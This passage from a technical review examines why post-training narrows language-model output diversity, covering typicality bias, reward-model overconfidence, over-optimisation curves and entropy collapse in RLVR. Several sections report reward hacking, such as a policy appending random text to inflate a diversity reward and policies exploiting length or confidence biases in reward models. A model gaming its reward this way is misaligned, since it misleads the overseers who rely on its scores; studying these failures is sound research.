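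Zhang and colleagues also report that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, based on one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model scored 22.5% for diversity. After DPO, the model scored 5.3% with ordinary prompts and about 15% with Verbalized Sampling. Since the model had kept about a quarter of its original diversity with ordinary prompts, the method restored a little over half of what post-training had removed.

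Most of the improvement in creative writing came from asking for a plain list, which accounts for about 60% of the gain for stories, two-thirds for poems and nearly nine-tenths for jokes. A simple explanation, which doesn't involve the base model's distribution, is that the user has asked for several jokes and the first is already in the text when the model writes the second. The experiments in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also support this. On simple questions with many right answers, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the right answers when a plain prompt asked for all of them and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 89%.

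Stated probabilities matter more when the aim is to reproduce how common each answer is. For the names of US states, Zhang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a model's answers and the states' frequencies in a large web corpus. For GPT-4.1, it was 0.54 with single answers, 0.44 with a plain list and 0.14 with stated probabilities. A list that names every state once gives each state equal weight, so it cannot show that California comes up more often than Wyoming. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a later version of the paper extends the comparison to countries and programming languages.

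Other researchers have since found the same gap between what tuned models can describe and what they produce when sampled. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the models' descriptions of survey responses were closer to the real data than their repeated answers. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models likewise matched human behaviour better when they stated a distribution. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on travel destinations from one US airport. Repeated requests for a single destination produced a degenerate distribution even at a temperature of 1.0, although the model gave a rich one when asked to describe the distribution.

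All this is good evidence that post-training leaves much of a model's knowledge of the alternatives intact. But it does little to distinguish typicality bias from the other proposed causes, because none of the four requires a model to forget the answers it has stopped giving. An overconfident reward model or SFT on a narrow set of examples could reduce the replies to "tell me a joke" to a single joke and still leave the model able to list five. The proof also assumes a collapsed model and does not use α.

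A better test would check which answer the tuned model converges on. If typicality bias is the cause and the answers are equally good, it should be the answer that was already most likely under the base model, as the proof assumes. Janus's random numbers do not fit this prediction, since the tuned model's most likely number was not the base model's. But that tuned model had not gone through RLHF, so it is a poor test case for a theory about preference tuning. Comparing a preference-tuned model with its own base model over many prompts would be much more informative.

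### Do models acquire a taste for predictable text?

A model that has learned to write predictable text might also favour it when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on 7-billion-parameter models from two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each training stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and later judged other stories.

The researchers measured each story's predictability by its mean surprisal, the average of −log p over its tokens, under a language model. The outside measure uses the other family's base model. The family's own measure is the story's mean surprisal under the family's fully trained model minus that under its base model, so a negative value means that training made the story more predictable to the family's model.

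| Stage that wrote the stories | Outside measure, change from base | Family's own measure (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final (after RLVR) | −7.7% | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.243 |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | −0.139 |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | −24.0% | −0.325 |

When scored by models from the same family, the stories became more predictable from base to SFT and again from SFT to DPO, for all ten prompts in both families. OLMo-2's last stage increased predictability by almost nothing. These scores somewhat exaggerate the total change, because the base and final models each score some of their own stories, and a model predicts its own text more easily. OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories were not scored by the models that wrote them, and the DPO stories were still more predictable.

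On the outside measure, by contrast, the whole drop came with SFT, and DPO reversed a little of it. This measure approximates likelihood under a base model, which is how Zhang and colleagues define typicality. If annotators' taste for typical text were the main cause of the narrowing, preference tuning should have made the stories more likely under a base model, and here it did not. This is only weak evidence against typicality bias, because the differences between SFT and DPO are small and rest on ten prompts, and a set of stories can become more predictable on average without becoming more alike.

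For the judging test, the model from each stage compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed it both stories, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B. They repeated this with the stories in the opposite order and averaged the results. They then estimated how much the model's choice depended on the difference in predictability between the two stories, with length held fixed.

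Training barely changed this dependence. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded the base model's by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, a larger increase could have gone unnoticed. The largest 95% upper bound on the increase was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

Other habits changed more. When asked which story was "more creative", trained judges gave more weight to length and, by the final stage, to which story came first. They also failed a basic check with that wording. Zephyr's SFT model, for example, chose a story with its words shuffled over the original 87% of the time. Every judge passed when asked which story was "better", so the main result uses that wording.

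These judges are models, so the result cannot show that α is zero for human annotators. It also does not show what DPO rewarded. DPO's reward is a probability ratio, which can favour typical text even if the tuned model shows no preference for it when asked, because a model can learn to write what annotators liked without learning to rate it as better.

The result applies more directly to training in which models replace human annotators. If a developer used judges like these to label preference data, post-training would have added little typicality bias beyond what the base models already had. OLMo-2's base judge favoured predictable stories by about 6 percentage points for each nat per token, while the HelpSteer coefficient implies about 14 points when a choice is close to even. Zephyr's judges slightly favoured less predictable stories. The comparison with HelpSteer is rough because the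 two studies used different kinds of text and only one held length fixed. Each pair of stories came from two different stages of training, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for writing from a certain stage.

Larger judges may behave differently. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that model judges give higher scores than people do to text that is easy for the judge to predict. Model judges also favoured markdown formatting more than people did in a check in *Judging the Judges* (2026). Two people preferred answers with markdown 57% of the time, and four of the five model judges did so 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The check used only 30 pairs, but it is a reason not to treat model judges' preferences as a measurement of human preferences.

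### Reward models and familiar styles

A reward model can add its own biases to those of the annotators. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, four of them close to the best available, for sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. The data were 4,800 answers, written by 24 models in response to 2,400 prompts.

For each of ten language models, they calculated the likelihood it assigned to each answer and subtracted the median likelihood under the other nine. A high value means the answer is unusually close to that model's way of writing. They then correlated these values with the rewards. The absolute correlation averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 across the ten language models. But each reward model also had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with individual language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation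 in how it ranked answers.

Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, so reward models favour the styles of some language models and penalise those of others, rather than favouring familiar styles in general. Fein and colleagues suggest that this comes from the preference datasets, which contain a lot of text from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also cite Malik and colleagues (2026), who found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher.

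This bias differs from the one Zhang and colleagues measured, because subtracting the median removes whatever is likely under all the language models, which is most of what "typical" means in the HelpSteer regression. In the formula for the optimal policy, a reward for one model's style is part of the reward model's error, not part of α. It could still affect variety in a similar way, because a reward model that favours the style of the policy it is training gives that policy extra reward for writing even more like itself. Fein and colleagues advise developers to consider this when pairing a reward model with a policy.

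Fein and colleagues reduced several simpler biases, such as those towards length or a confident tone, by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, but they class sensitivity to model style among the biases that resist this kind of correction. They did not train policies against the five reward models, so we cannot tell from the correlations alone how far a policy would move towards a favoured style.

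## Training experiments with learned reward models: overconfidence and exploitation

A reward model's faults affect the variety of a policy's outputs only if the policy follows them, and training experiments can show how far it does. These experiments can also help separate two of the proposed causes of narrowing. An overconfident reward model exaggerates preferences that people have, while an exploited one rewards answers that people do not prefer.

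The learned score rises during training under both overconfidence and exploitation, so distinguishing them requires an independent measure of quality, such as human judgments or a reward model not used in training. Exploitation eventually lowers quality by that measure, whereas under overconfidence quality can hold steady or improve while variety disappears, because the surviving answer is the one most people prefer. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed at 0.86 to 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5, though nothing connects that loss to a reward model.

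But a perfectly calibrated reward model combined with a small β also removes minority answers without making the remaining ones worse, so steady quality with falling variety does not prove overconfidence. To show that overconfidence is responsible, researchers have to change the score gaps and see whether variety changes with them.

### How score gaps grow too large

When an annotator prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores A higher by 1, 0.05 if the gap is 3, and almost zero if it is 10. Because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, a network that could set the gap for each pair separately would make every gap as large as possible. If a hundred people had judged the pair and split 55 to 45, a gap of 0.20 would minimise the loss, but preference datasets often contain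 only one judgment per pair. Gaps stay moderate mainly because the same network has to fit many similar pairs, some with the opposite result, and because developers stop training early.

In 2023, Song and colleagues described a related fault they called reward collapse, which affects the reward model's scores rather than the policy's answers. When annotators rank several answers to a prompt, the training loss depends only on the order, not on the kind of prompt. A network flexible enough to fit every ranking therefore learns to give the answers to every prompt the same set of scores. With three ranked answers and scores from 0 to 1, the loss is lowest at 1, 0.5 and 0, whatever the prompt.

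Three answers to a question with one right answer should score something like 1, 0 and 0, while three good poems written for the same prompt should score about the same. Reward collapse gives both prompts gaps of 0.5, and at β = 0.1 each gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the next by about 148. This is harmless for the factual question, because it favours the right answer, but it nearly eliminates two of the good poems. Song and colleagues proposed a loss that depends on the prompt, which reduced the problem when they trained reward models. Their result leaves open whether the same change would make a policy's answers more varied.

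More recent scores suggest that reward models in ordinary use avoid the extreme form of this fault. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used Skywork Reward V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, to score five answers to each of 3,854 prompts. The median gap between the best and worst scores was 17.93, but the gap was below 4.88 for 5% of prompts and above 38.25 for another 5%. Complete reward collapse would have produced the same gap for every prompt. This does not contradict the theory, which concerns a reward model that has fully fitted its training rankings. Some of the variation must also come from the answers, because the models that wrote them differed in strength.

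The size of the gaps is harder to reconcile with calibration. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 17.93 means that people would prefer the best answer about 60 million times for every time they preferred the worst. Even a gap of 4.88 means that they would prefer the higher-scoring answer more than 99% of the time. No preference dataset is large enough to support a ratio of 60 million to one. But developers often rescale scores before RL, so large raw gaps do not show how strongly the reward would affect a policy.

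The training methods in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* avoid the problem of scale by using only the ranks of answers. This removes exaggerated gaps, but a rank does not show whether an answer won narrowly or by a wide margin, so the information that two answers were about equally good is still missing.

### Softened and uncertainty-aware rewards

Only the ratio of reward to the KL penalty coefficient β affects the optimal policy, so experiments that vary β also test uniformly softened rewards. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared β = 0.05 with β = 0.075 and found that changing β affected diversity more than changing the sampling temperature during training. Its method, which adds a bonus for novelty, produced more varied answers than ordinary RLHF at the same β without lowering the reward model's score.

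That score was also the measure of alignment quality, so it could not reveal exploitation. Varying β also cannot show that the original gaps were too large, because a stronger penalty would preserve more variety even with a calibrated reward. A test of overconfidence would have to shrink the gaps mainly where annotators disagree.

Research on uncertainty-aware reward models comes close to this but has mostly had a different aim. Many of these methods train an ensemble of reward models and lower the reward for answers that the members score differently. Suppose all five members give answer A a score of 4, while four give B a score of 6 and the fifth gives it 1. B has the higher average, 5 against 4. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two more cautious ways to combine the scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score,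 so A gets 4 and B gets 1. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance of B's scores is 4, so with a weight of 0.5 its reward drops to 3, while A's stays at 4 because its scores don't vary.

Other work tries to reduce the compute this requires or make it more reliable. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) addresses how to estimate uncertainty without training a full ensemble. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) addresses the concern that the members of an ensemble may be too similar. "Diverse" in its title describes the reward models, not the policy's answers.

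These penalties can protect against an error that only some of the reward models make, but they do not correct overconfidence that all of them share. If every model turns a 55 to 45 preference into a reward gap of 2.2, which implies 90 to 10, there is no disagreement to penalise and the policy is trained on the full exaggerated gap. The penalties could even reduce variety, because reward models may disagree more about unusual answers than about familiar ones.

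Better calibration may not improve a policy much either. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that Gleave and Irving (2022) found an ensemble built on one shared network to be significantly better calibrated, but that better calibration was only weakly correlated with performance on summarisation. Performance and variety are different outcomes, so the finding does not settle whether calibration would preserve minority answers.

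### Reward models that favour confident answers

"Overconfidence" can also mean that a model states more confidence in its answers than their accuracy warrants. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour answers that express high confidence. They added a stated confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

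A reward model can score high stated confidence too favourably even if its other score gaps are the right size. A policy that states high confidence because this raises its score is exploiting that error. Leng and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this when they compared two language models before and after preference tuning. Stated confidence varied from question to question before tuning, but was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

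They then fine-tuned a reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. To isolate its effect, they trained one policy with the corrected reward model and another with the original, using the same prompts and RL algorithm. The policy trained with the corrected reward model stated confidence that matched its accuracy more closely. On school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the correction had a calibration error 6.44 percentage points lower than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

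The experiment shows that correcting a reward model can change a policy's behaviour even when the rest of the RL training stays the same. But Leng and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy, not how much the policy's answers to one prompt varied.

### The over-optimisation curve

The classic experiment on exploitation is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every point in training, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against each proxy. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

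They optimised in two ways, RL and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score follows

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

RL: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation wears it away. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at d = a/b. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score rises by 1.25 at d = 2.5 and loses all of that gain by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results for n up to 60,000.

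Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before the gold score began to fall. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers by proxy score then partly favours answers whose noise happens to be high, but the gold score still rises, on average, half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy might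 learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. Some exploitation can therefore occur while the gold score is still rising, and a fall in the gold score is a sign of a more serious kind of exploitation.

Their design also makes overconfidence an unlikely explanation for the fall in the gold score, which happened because the proxies put some answers in the wrong order. The gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as the winner, however small the margin, which encouraged the proxies to exaggerate small differences. But best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, and most of the RL runs had no KL penalty, so the size of the gaps did not affect which policy was optimal.

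Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It acted like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They did not measure the variety of outputs, and KL divergence cannot substitute for that measure, because a policy can move far from its starting point by writing different answers as well as by writing fewer kinds of answer.

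The same curve appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. In a medical task, independently measured quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score on the training rubric kept rising to 72%. In a science task, quality dropped 22 points from its peak.

### From a slight preference to exploitation

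Overconfidence and exploitation can also be stages of one process. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined summaries written by models trained against an ensemble of reward models. In the preference data, annotators slightly favoured summaries that copied from the document. After RLHF, the longest stretch of text shared with the document doubled. For general requests, preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones, but after RLHF the policy's answers were much longer than either.

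Magnifying a small preference can thus push the policy past the point where people still hold that preference. For example, people who like an occasional quotation may not want a summary made mostly of quotations. At that point, the reward model is rewarding something people would reject, rather than exaggerating a real preference.

The ensemble did not prevent this because its members shared the same errors. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, every member gave high scores to very short summaries. The policy learned to write short, less specific summaries that left out numbers. Exploitation could plausibly lead to mode collapse in this way, because there are fewer ways to write a short, vague summary than a detailed one.

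### Exploitation with and without loss of variety

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, measured output similarity directly while varying the KL penalty. Their method uses a reward model without RL. At each training step, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model writes a batch of answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the LLaMA model learns to imitate it.

To measure collapse, they compared pairs of answers using METEOR, a metric designed to compare machine translations with reference translations. A high score here means that two answers have similar wording. Without a KL penalty, the model reached the highest rewards, but its answers became very similar to each other. With a penalty of 0.35, the rewards were slightly lower and the similarity was almost the same as in the original LLaMA model. When they tried penalties from 0 to 0.5, a wider range of settings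 produced both high rewards and varied answers if training started from an instruction-tuned model.

The paired answers came from the same dataset but not necessarily from the same prompt, so the metric mainly measures sameness across prompts. A policy could score well on it and still give the same answer every time it is asked a particular question. Some of the tuned models added irrelevant platitudes to every answer, and others claimed to work in technical support for a large company. The OpenAI model that turned every story into a wedding party had a similar habit.

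Mukobi and colleagues describe such collapse as a symptom of exploitation, but their runs with and without a penalty do not establish that. The researchers scored answers with a second reward model trained on different prompts, and its scores closely matched the first model's. Two reward models that share a bias can both give a bad answer a high score. As a more independent check, GPT-4 ranked the eight main models. It placed both RLHF models and the SuperHF model that started from plain LLaMA low, which suggests over-optimisation, and placed the SuperHF model that started from instruction tuning highest. This ranking covered the best models from each method, so it does not show how much quality the unpenalised run had lost.

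SuperHF trains only on the highest-scoring answer in each batch, so stretching or shrinking the gaps between scores would leave its training data unchanged. Exaggerated gaps therefore cannot explain why the model collapsed when trained without a penalty. The policy may have exploited errors in the ranking, or repeated selection may have removed alternatives that were only slightly worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was also trained to imitate highly rated samples, and SuperHF shows that repeating a similar procedure can cause collapse.

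Exploitation can also increase variety. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes training that rewarded both correct answers to mathematics problems and differences between answers. The model learned to give the correct answer first and then add random text, which increased measured diversity without giving the user another solution. Requiring the added text to be similar to the prompt did not help, because the model switched to irrelevant text that superficially resembled the prompt. The problem did not occur when a reward model judged the whole response.

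Hand-written rewards produced a similar result in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024). Rewarding longer answers to every type of question lowered the score from an independent reward model. The policies also gave excessively diverse answers, even when the question did not call for diversity. Rewards that depended on the type of question worked better, which supports Song and colleagues' view that open and closed questions need different treatment.

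*ReNFT* (2026) began with an image-generation model that had severely exploited its reward and lost diversity. Further training increased a measure of diversity by 58.8% on one benchmark and 55.0% on another, while keeping about 99% of the reward. Many alternatives to the collapsed images must therefore have scored almost as well. If language models behave similarly, much of the variety they lose may consist of answers that score almost the same as the ones they still give.

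There is also evidence that language models can lose variety without an obvious loss of quality. In the Olmo 3 comparison, Karouzos and colleagues found that a model judge preferred the fully trained models' answers. On two summarisation tasks, the fully trained models had win rates of 83 to 95%, against 26 to 48% for the base model. Exploitation severe enough to ruin the answers is therefore unlikely to be a general explanation for that pipeline's loss of variety. Milder exploitation is still possible, especially if the judge shares some of the reward's biases.

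*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues that collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs, is a separate problem from a misspecified reward. It can happen even when the reward has no faults, although reward exploitation makes it worse.

### Has anyone changed only the reward model?

None of these experiments measures how the variety of answers changes when one learned reward model replaces another and the policy's training otherwise stays the same. Gao and colleagues came close when they changed the size of the proxy reward model while keeping its training data, the policy and the algorithm fixed, but they measured only reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a fixed pool of 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and changed the reward model that selected among them. Reward models trained on noisier labels or less data led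 to more exploitation. This study involved no policy training, and it also measured the true reward rather than variety.

Leng and colleagues trained policies with two different reward models, but examined the policies' stated confidence. The experiments with hand-written rewards measured both diversity and independent quality, but did not replace a learned reward model. Slocum and colleagues changed the weight on entropy in the objective, which tests how strongly training magnifies preferences, not whether those preferences were exaggerated.

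To test overconfidence directly, researchers could train two reward models on pairs that many people have judged, one on the majority's choice alone and the other on the full split of votes. They would choose versions of the two models that rank answers in nearly the same order and rescale their scores to the same average gap, since a difference in overall scale would act like a change in β. If the policy trained with the full-split model gave more varied answers of equal quality, exaggerated gaps on contested pairs would be the likely cause of the other policy's narrower output. To test exploitation, researchers would instead correct the reward model's rankings where it had put answers in the wrong order, and check whether both quality and variety recovered.

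## Training experiments with checkable rewards: why policy entropy falls

Policies trained with RLVR tend to lose most of their entropy early in training, even though RLVR uses no annotators who might prefer familiar text and no learned reward model that might be overconfident or exploitable. Many of the experiments apply RLVR directly to base models, so earlier preference tuning cannot explain the drop in entropy either.

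Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that policy entropy collapsed in every run where they did nothing to prevent it. They trained 11 open models from four families, using three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual accuracy gains. Entropy then kept falling towards zero while accuracy levelled off.

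They found that one formula described the relation well:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here R is the score on a validation set, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. A curve fitted to the first 36 updates predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. The formula implies a maximum score of b − a, reached when entropy is zero. If entropy is well below 1, exp(H) is roughly 1 + H, so the curve is almost a straight line. A policy that has lost three-quarters of its entropy should then have made about three-quarters of its gains, as these models had.

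Cui and colleagues conclude that models trade entropy for performance. But accuracy and entropy both change steadily during training, so a close fit between them does not show that gaining accuracy requires losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its level before RL. After an early dip, the entropy of their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, returned to about that level. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, still rose to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% without the bonus.

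Comparisons between training methods do not support a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy either. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two Qwen models with six RL methods and found that the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. On the smaller model, one of the methods with the lowest final entropy had the highest average accuracy. The formula seems to describe ordinary runs without intervention, not a trade-off that applies to every model.

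### Which updates lower entropy

Cui and colleagues also derived a rule for the direction in which entropy moves. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every option. It turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. An option can be a next token or, in a simplified example, a whole answer. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz, each probability changes by about

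Δp = p · (Δz − average Δz)

where each option counts towards the average in proportion to its probability. Since entropy is −Σ p log p, it changes by about −Σ Δp log p. The derivative has another term, −Σ Δp, but this is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Substituting for Δp gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ p · (Δz − average Δz) · log p = −Cov(log p, Δz)

Entropy therefore falls when the logits that rise most belong to options that were already likely.

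To predict entropy from rewards, we also need to know how rewards change the logits. An option's advantage A is its reward minus the policy's average reward. An ordinary gradient step on the average reward changes each logit by η · p · A, where η is the learning rate. The natural gradient, which measures a step by how far the probabilities move rather than how far the logits move, changes each logit by η · A. For the natural gradient, the rule becomes

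ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, A)

Entropy falls if training rewards likely options or penalises unlikely ones. It rises if training rewards unlikely options or penalises likely ones.

Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 48% and 32%, and a wrong answer 20%. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The average advantage is zero, so the covariance is the sum of p · A · log p:

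0.48 · 0.2 · log 0.48 + 0.32 · 0.2 · log 0.32 − 0.20 · 0.8 · log 0.20 ≈ +0.11

Entropy falls, because training is taking probability away from an answer that was already unlikely.

Now suppose the model gives one correct answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 80% of the time. The advantages are 0.8 and −0.2, and the covariance is about −0.22, so entropy rises. It keeps rising until the two answers are equally likely, then falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. Correcting a confident mistake can therefore raise entropy for a while, but further training on the correct answer lowers it again.

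Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. One would expect this if a model already tends to assign higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did before Jin and colleagues trained it.

Most of these experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The original version of GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Likely tokens turn up most often in the samples, so they receive most of the reinforcement from correct answers and most of the weakening from wrong ones.

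Jin and colleagues checked this by restricting which tokens the model trained on. Its entropy was 0.015 with only zero- or positive-advantage tokens, 0.88 with only zero- or negative-advantage tokens, and 0.018 with ordinary GRPO. Reinforcing successful answers was therefore enough to produce the collapse. They also found that the variety of a model's responses closely followed its entropy during training, so the collapse affected the text as well as the probabilities.

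### How well does the covariance rule predict real training?

Two groups have tested the rule on language models and reached very different results. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared the rule's estimates with measured changes in entropy at individual tokens during GRPO training. The correlation was between zero and 0.05 for three models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues instead measured changes in entropy between successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The rule predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 cases, and the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.97.

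The two groups put different quantities into the rule. Yu and colleagues calculated Cov(log p, Δz) from the measured changes in logits between checkpoints. A close fit confirms the calculus, which must hold for small changes. Hao and colleagues tested an estimate based on advantages, which also assumes that each logit's change during training has a simple relation to its advantage.

That assumption is doubtful in a real network. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update that makes a word more likely in one sentence also changes logits in many others. AdamW, a commonly used optimiser, also adjusts each parameter's step according to past gradients. These complications matter less to Yu and colleagues' test, because the measured logit changes already include their effects.

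The studies also measured changes at different scales. Hao and colleagues looked at single tokens, where changes are noisy, while Yu and colleagues compared overall changes between checkpoints, where much of the noise can cancel out. Hao and colleagues also blame the original estimate's assumption that entropy is the same for every prompt in a batch. Their own formula, which accounts for each token's surroundings, had correlations of about 0.4 with the measured changes, much better than the original estimate but still far from exact.

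Experiments that restrict particular updates provide more direct evidence for the rule. Cui and colleagues found that a small fraction of tokens accounts for a disproportionate share of the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method excludes some of these tokens from the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to these tokens. Once entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to their training code. KL-Cov also raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks above GRPO's, from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

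Jin and colleagues compared Clip-Cov with a method that ignored a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages. Entropy was 0.21 with Clip-Cov, 0.06 with the random method and 0.02 with ordinary GRPO. Choosing tokens by covariance therefore preserved more entropy than choosing them at random, as the rule predicts, although the two methods may not have ignored the same number of tokens. Average accuracy on single attempts was about 45% with all three.

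### Why the likelier of two correct answers can win

In the example with two correct answers, the natural gradient lowers entropy without favouring either answer. Both have an advantage of 0.2, so their logits rise by the same amount and their probabilities stay in a ratio of 3 to 2, ending at 60% and 40%.

The ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the answer's current probability. The logit of the 48% answer rises by 0.096η, while that of the 32% answer rises by only 0.064η. Sinha, Elango and Liu describe this rich-get-richer effect in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. For any two answers i and j, they show that

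rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j

If two correct answers have the same positive advantage, the likelier one gains faster, which makes its next gain larger relative to the other's.

The effect slows as the policy improves, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the probability of a mistake. In the example, under the ordinary gradient, the odds between the two correct answers rise from 1.5:1 to about 3:1 by the time the probability of the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. They reach about 7:1 when it has fallen to 0.1%, which takes roughly nine times as long.

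Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm. The natural gradient keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. If every answer is correct, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change under either gradient. A KL penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference model's ratio, which the penalised optimum preserves. But RLVR pipelines often omit the penalty, and AdamW follows neither idealised gradient exactly.

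Chance in sampling also affects which answers are reinforced. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight, and when it is missing, any rewards in the group reinforce only other answers. Occasionally the rarer answer may happen to be sampled more often early in training and be reinforced instead. This could explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with the numbers 1 and 2 settled on the number the model had initially used less.

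Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by only 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end it went to the first almost every time, even with an entropy bonus.

To fix this, they divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If six of ten samples give one correct answer and three give another, each copy of the first earns 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and each copy of the second earns 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The two answers receive the same total reward. The method aims to make all correct answers equally likely when they are worth the same.

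They tested the corrected rewards on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model must propose many different explanations that fit some evidence. Samples from the model trained with ordinary GRPO covered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 10% of the valid Boolean programs. The corrected rewards raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. Both versions used the same sampling budget and a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

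This shows that how RL weights successful samples can greatly affect variety, even when the checker stays the same. It doesn't show that the rich-get-richer effect caused the whole difference, because the correction also boosts answers that were rare before training. The method also requires a way to tell when two samples have reached the same outcome, which is easy for a causal graph but much harder for an essay.

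### Clipping and random rewards

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the policy close to the version that generated them, it tracks the ratio between each token's new and old probability. With the usual limits of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative.

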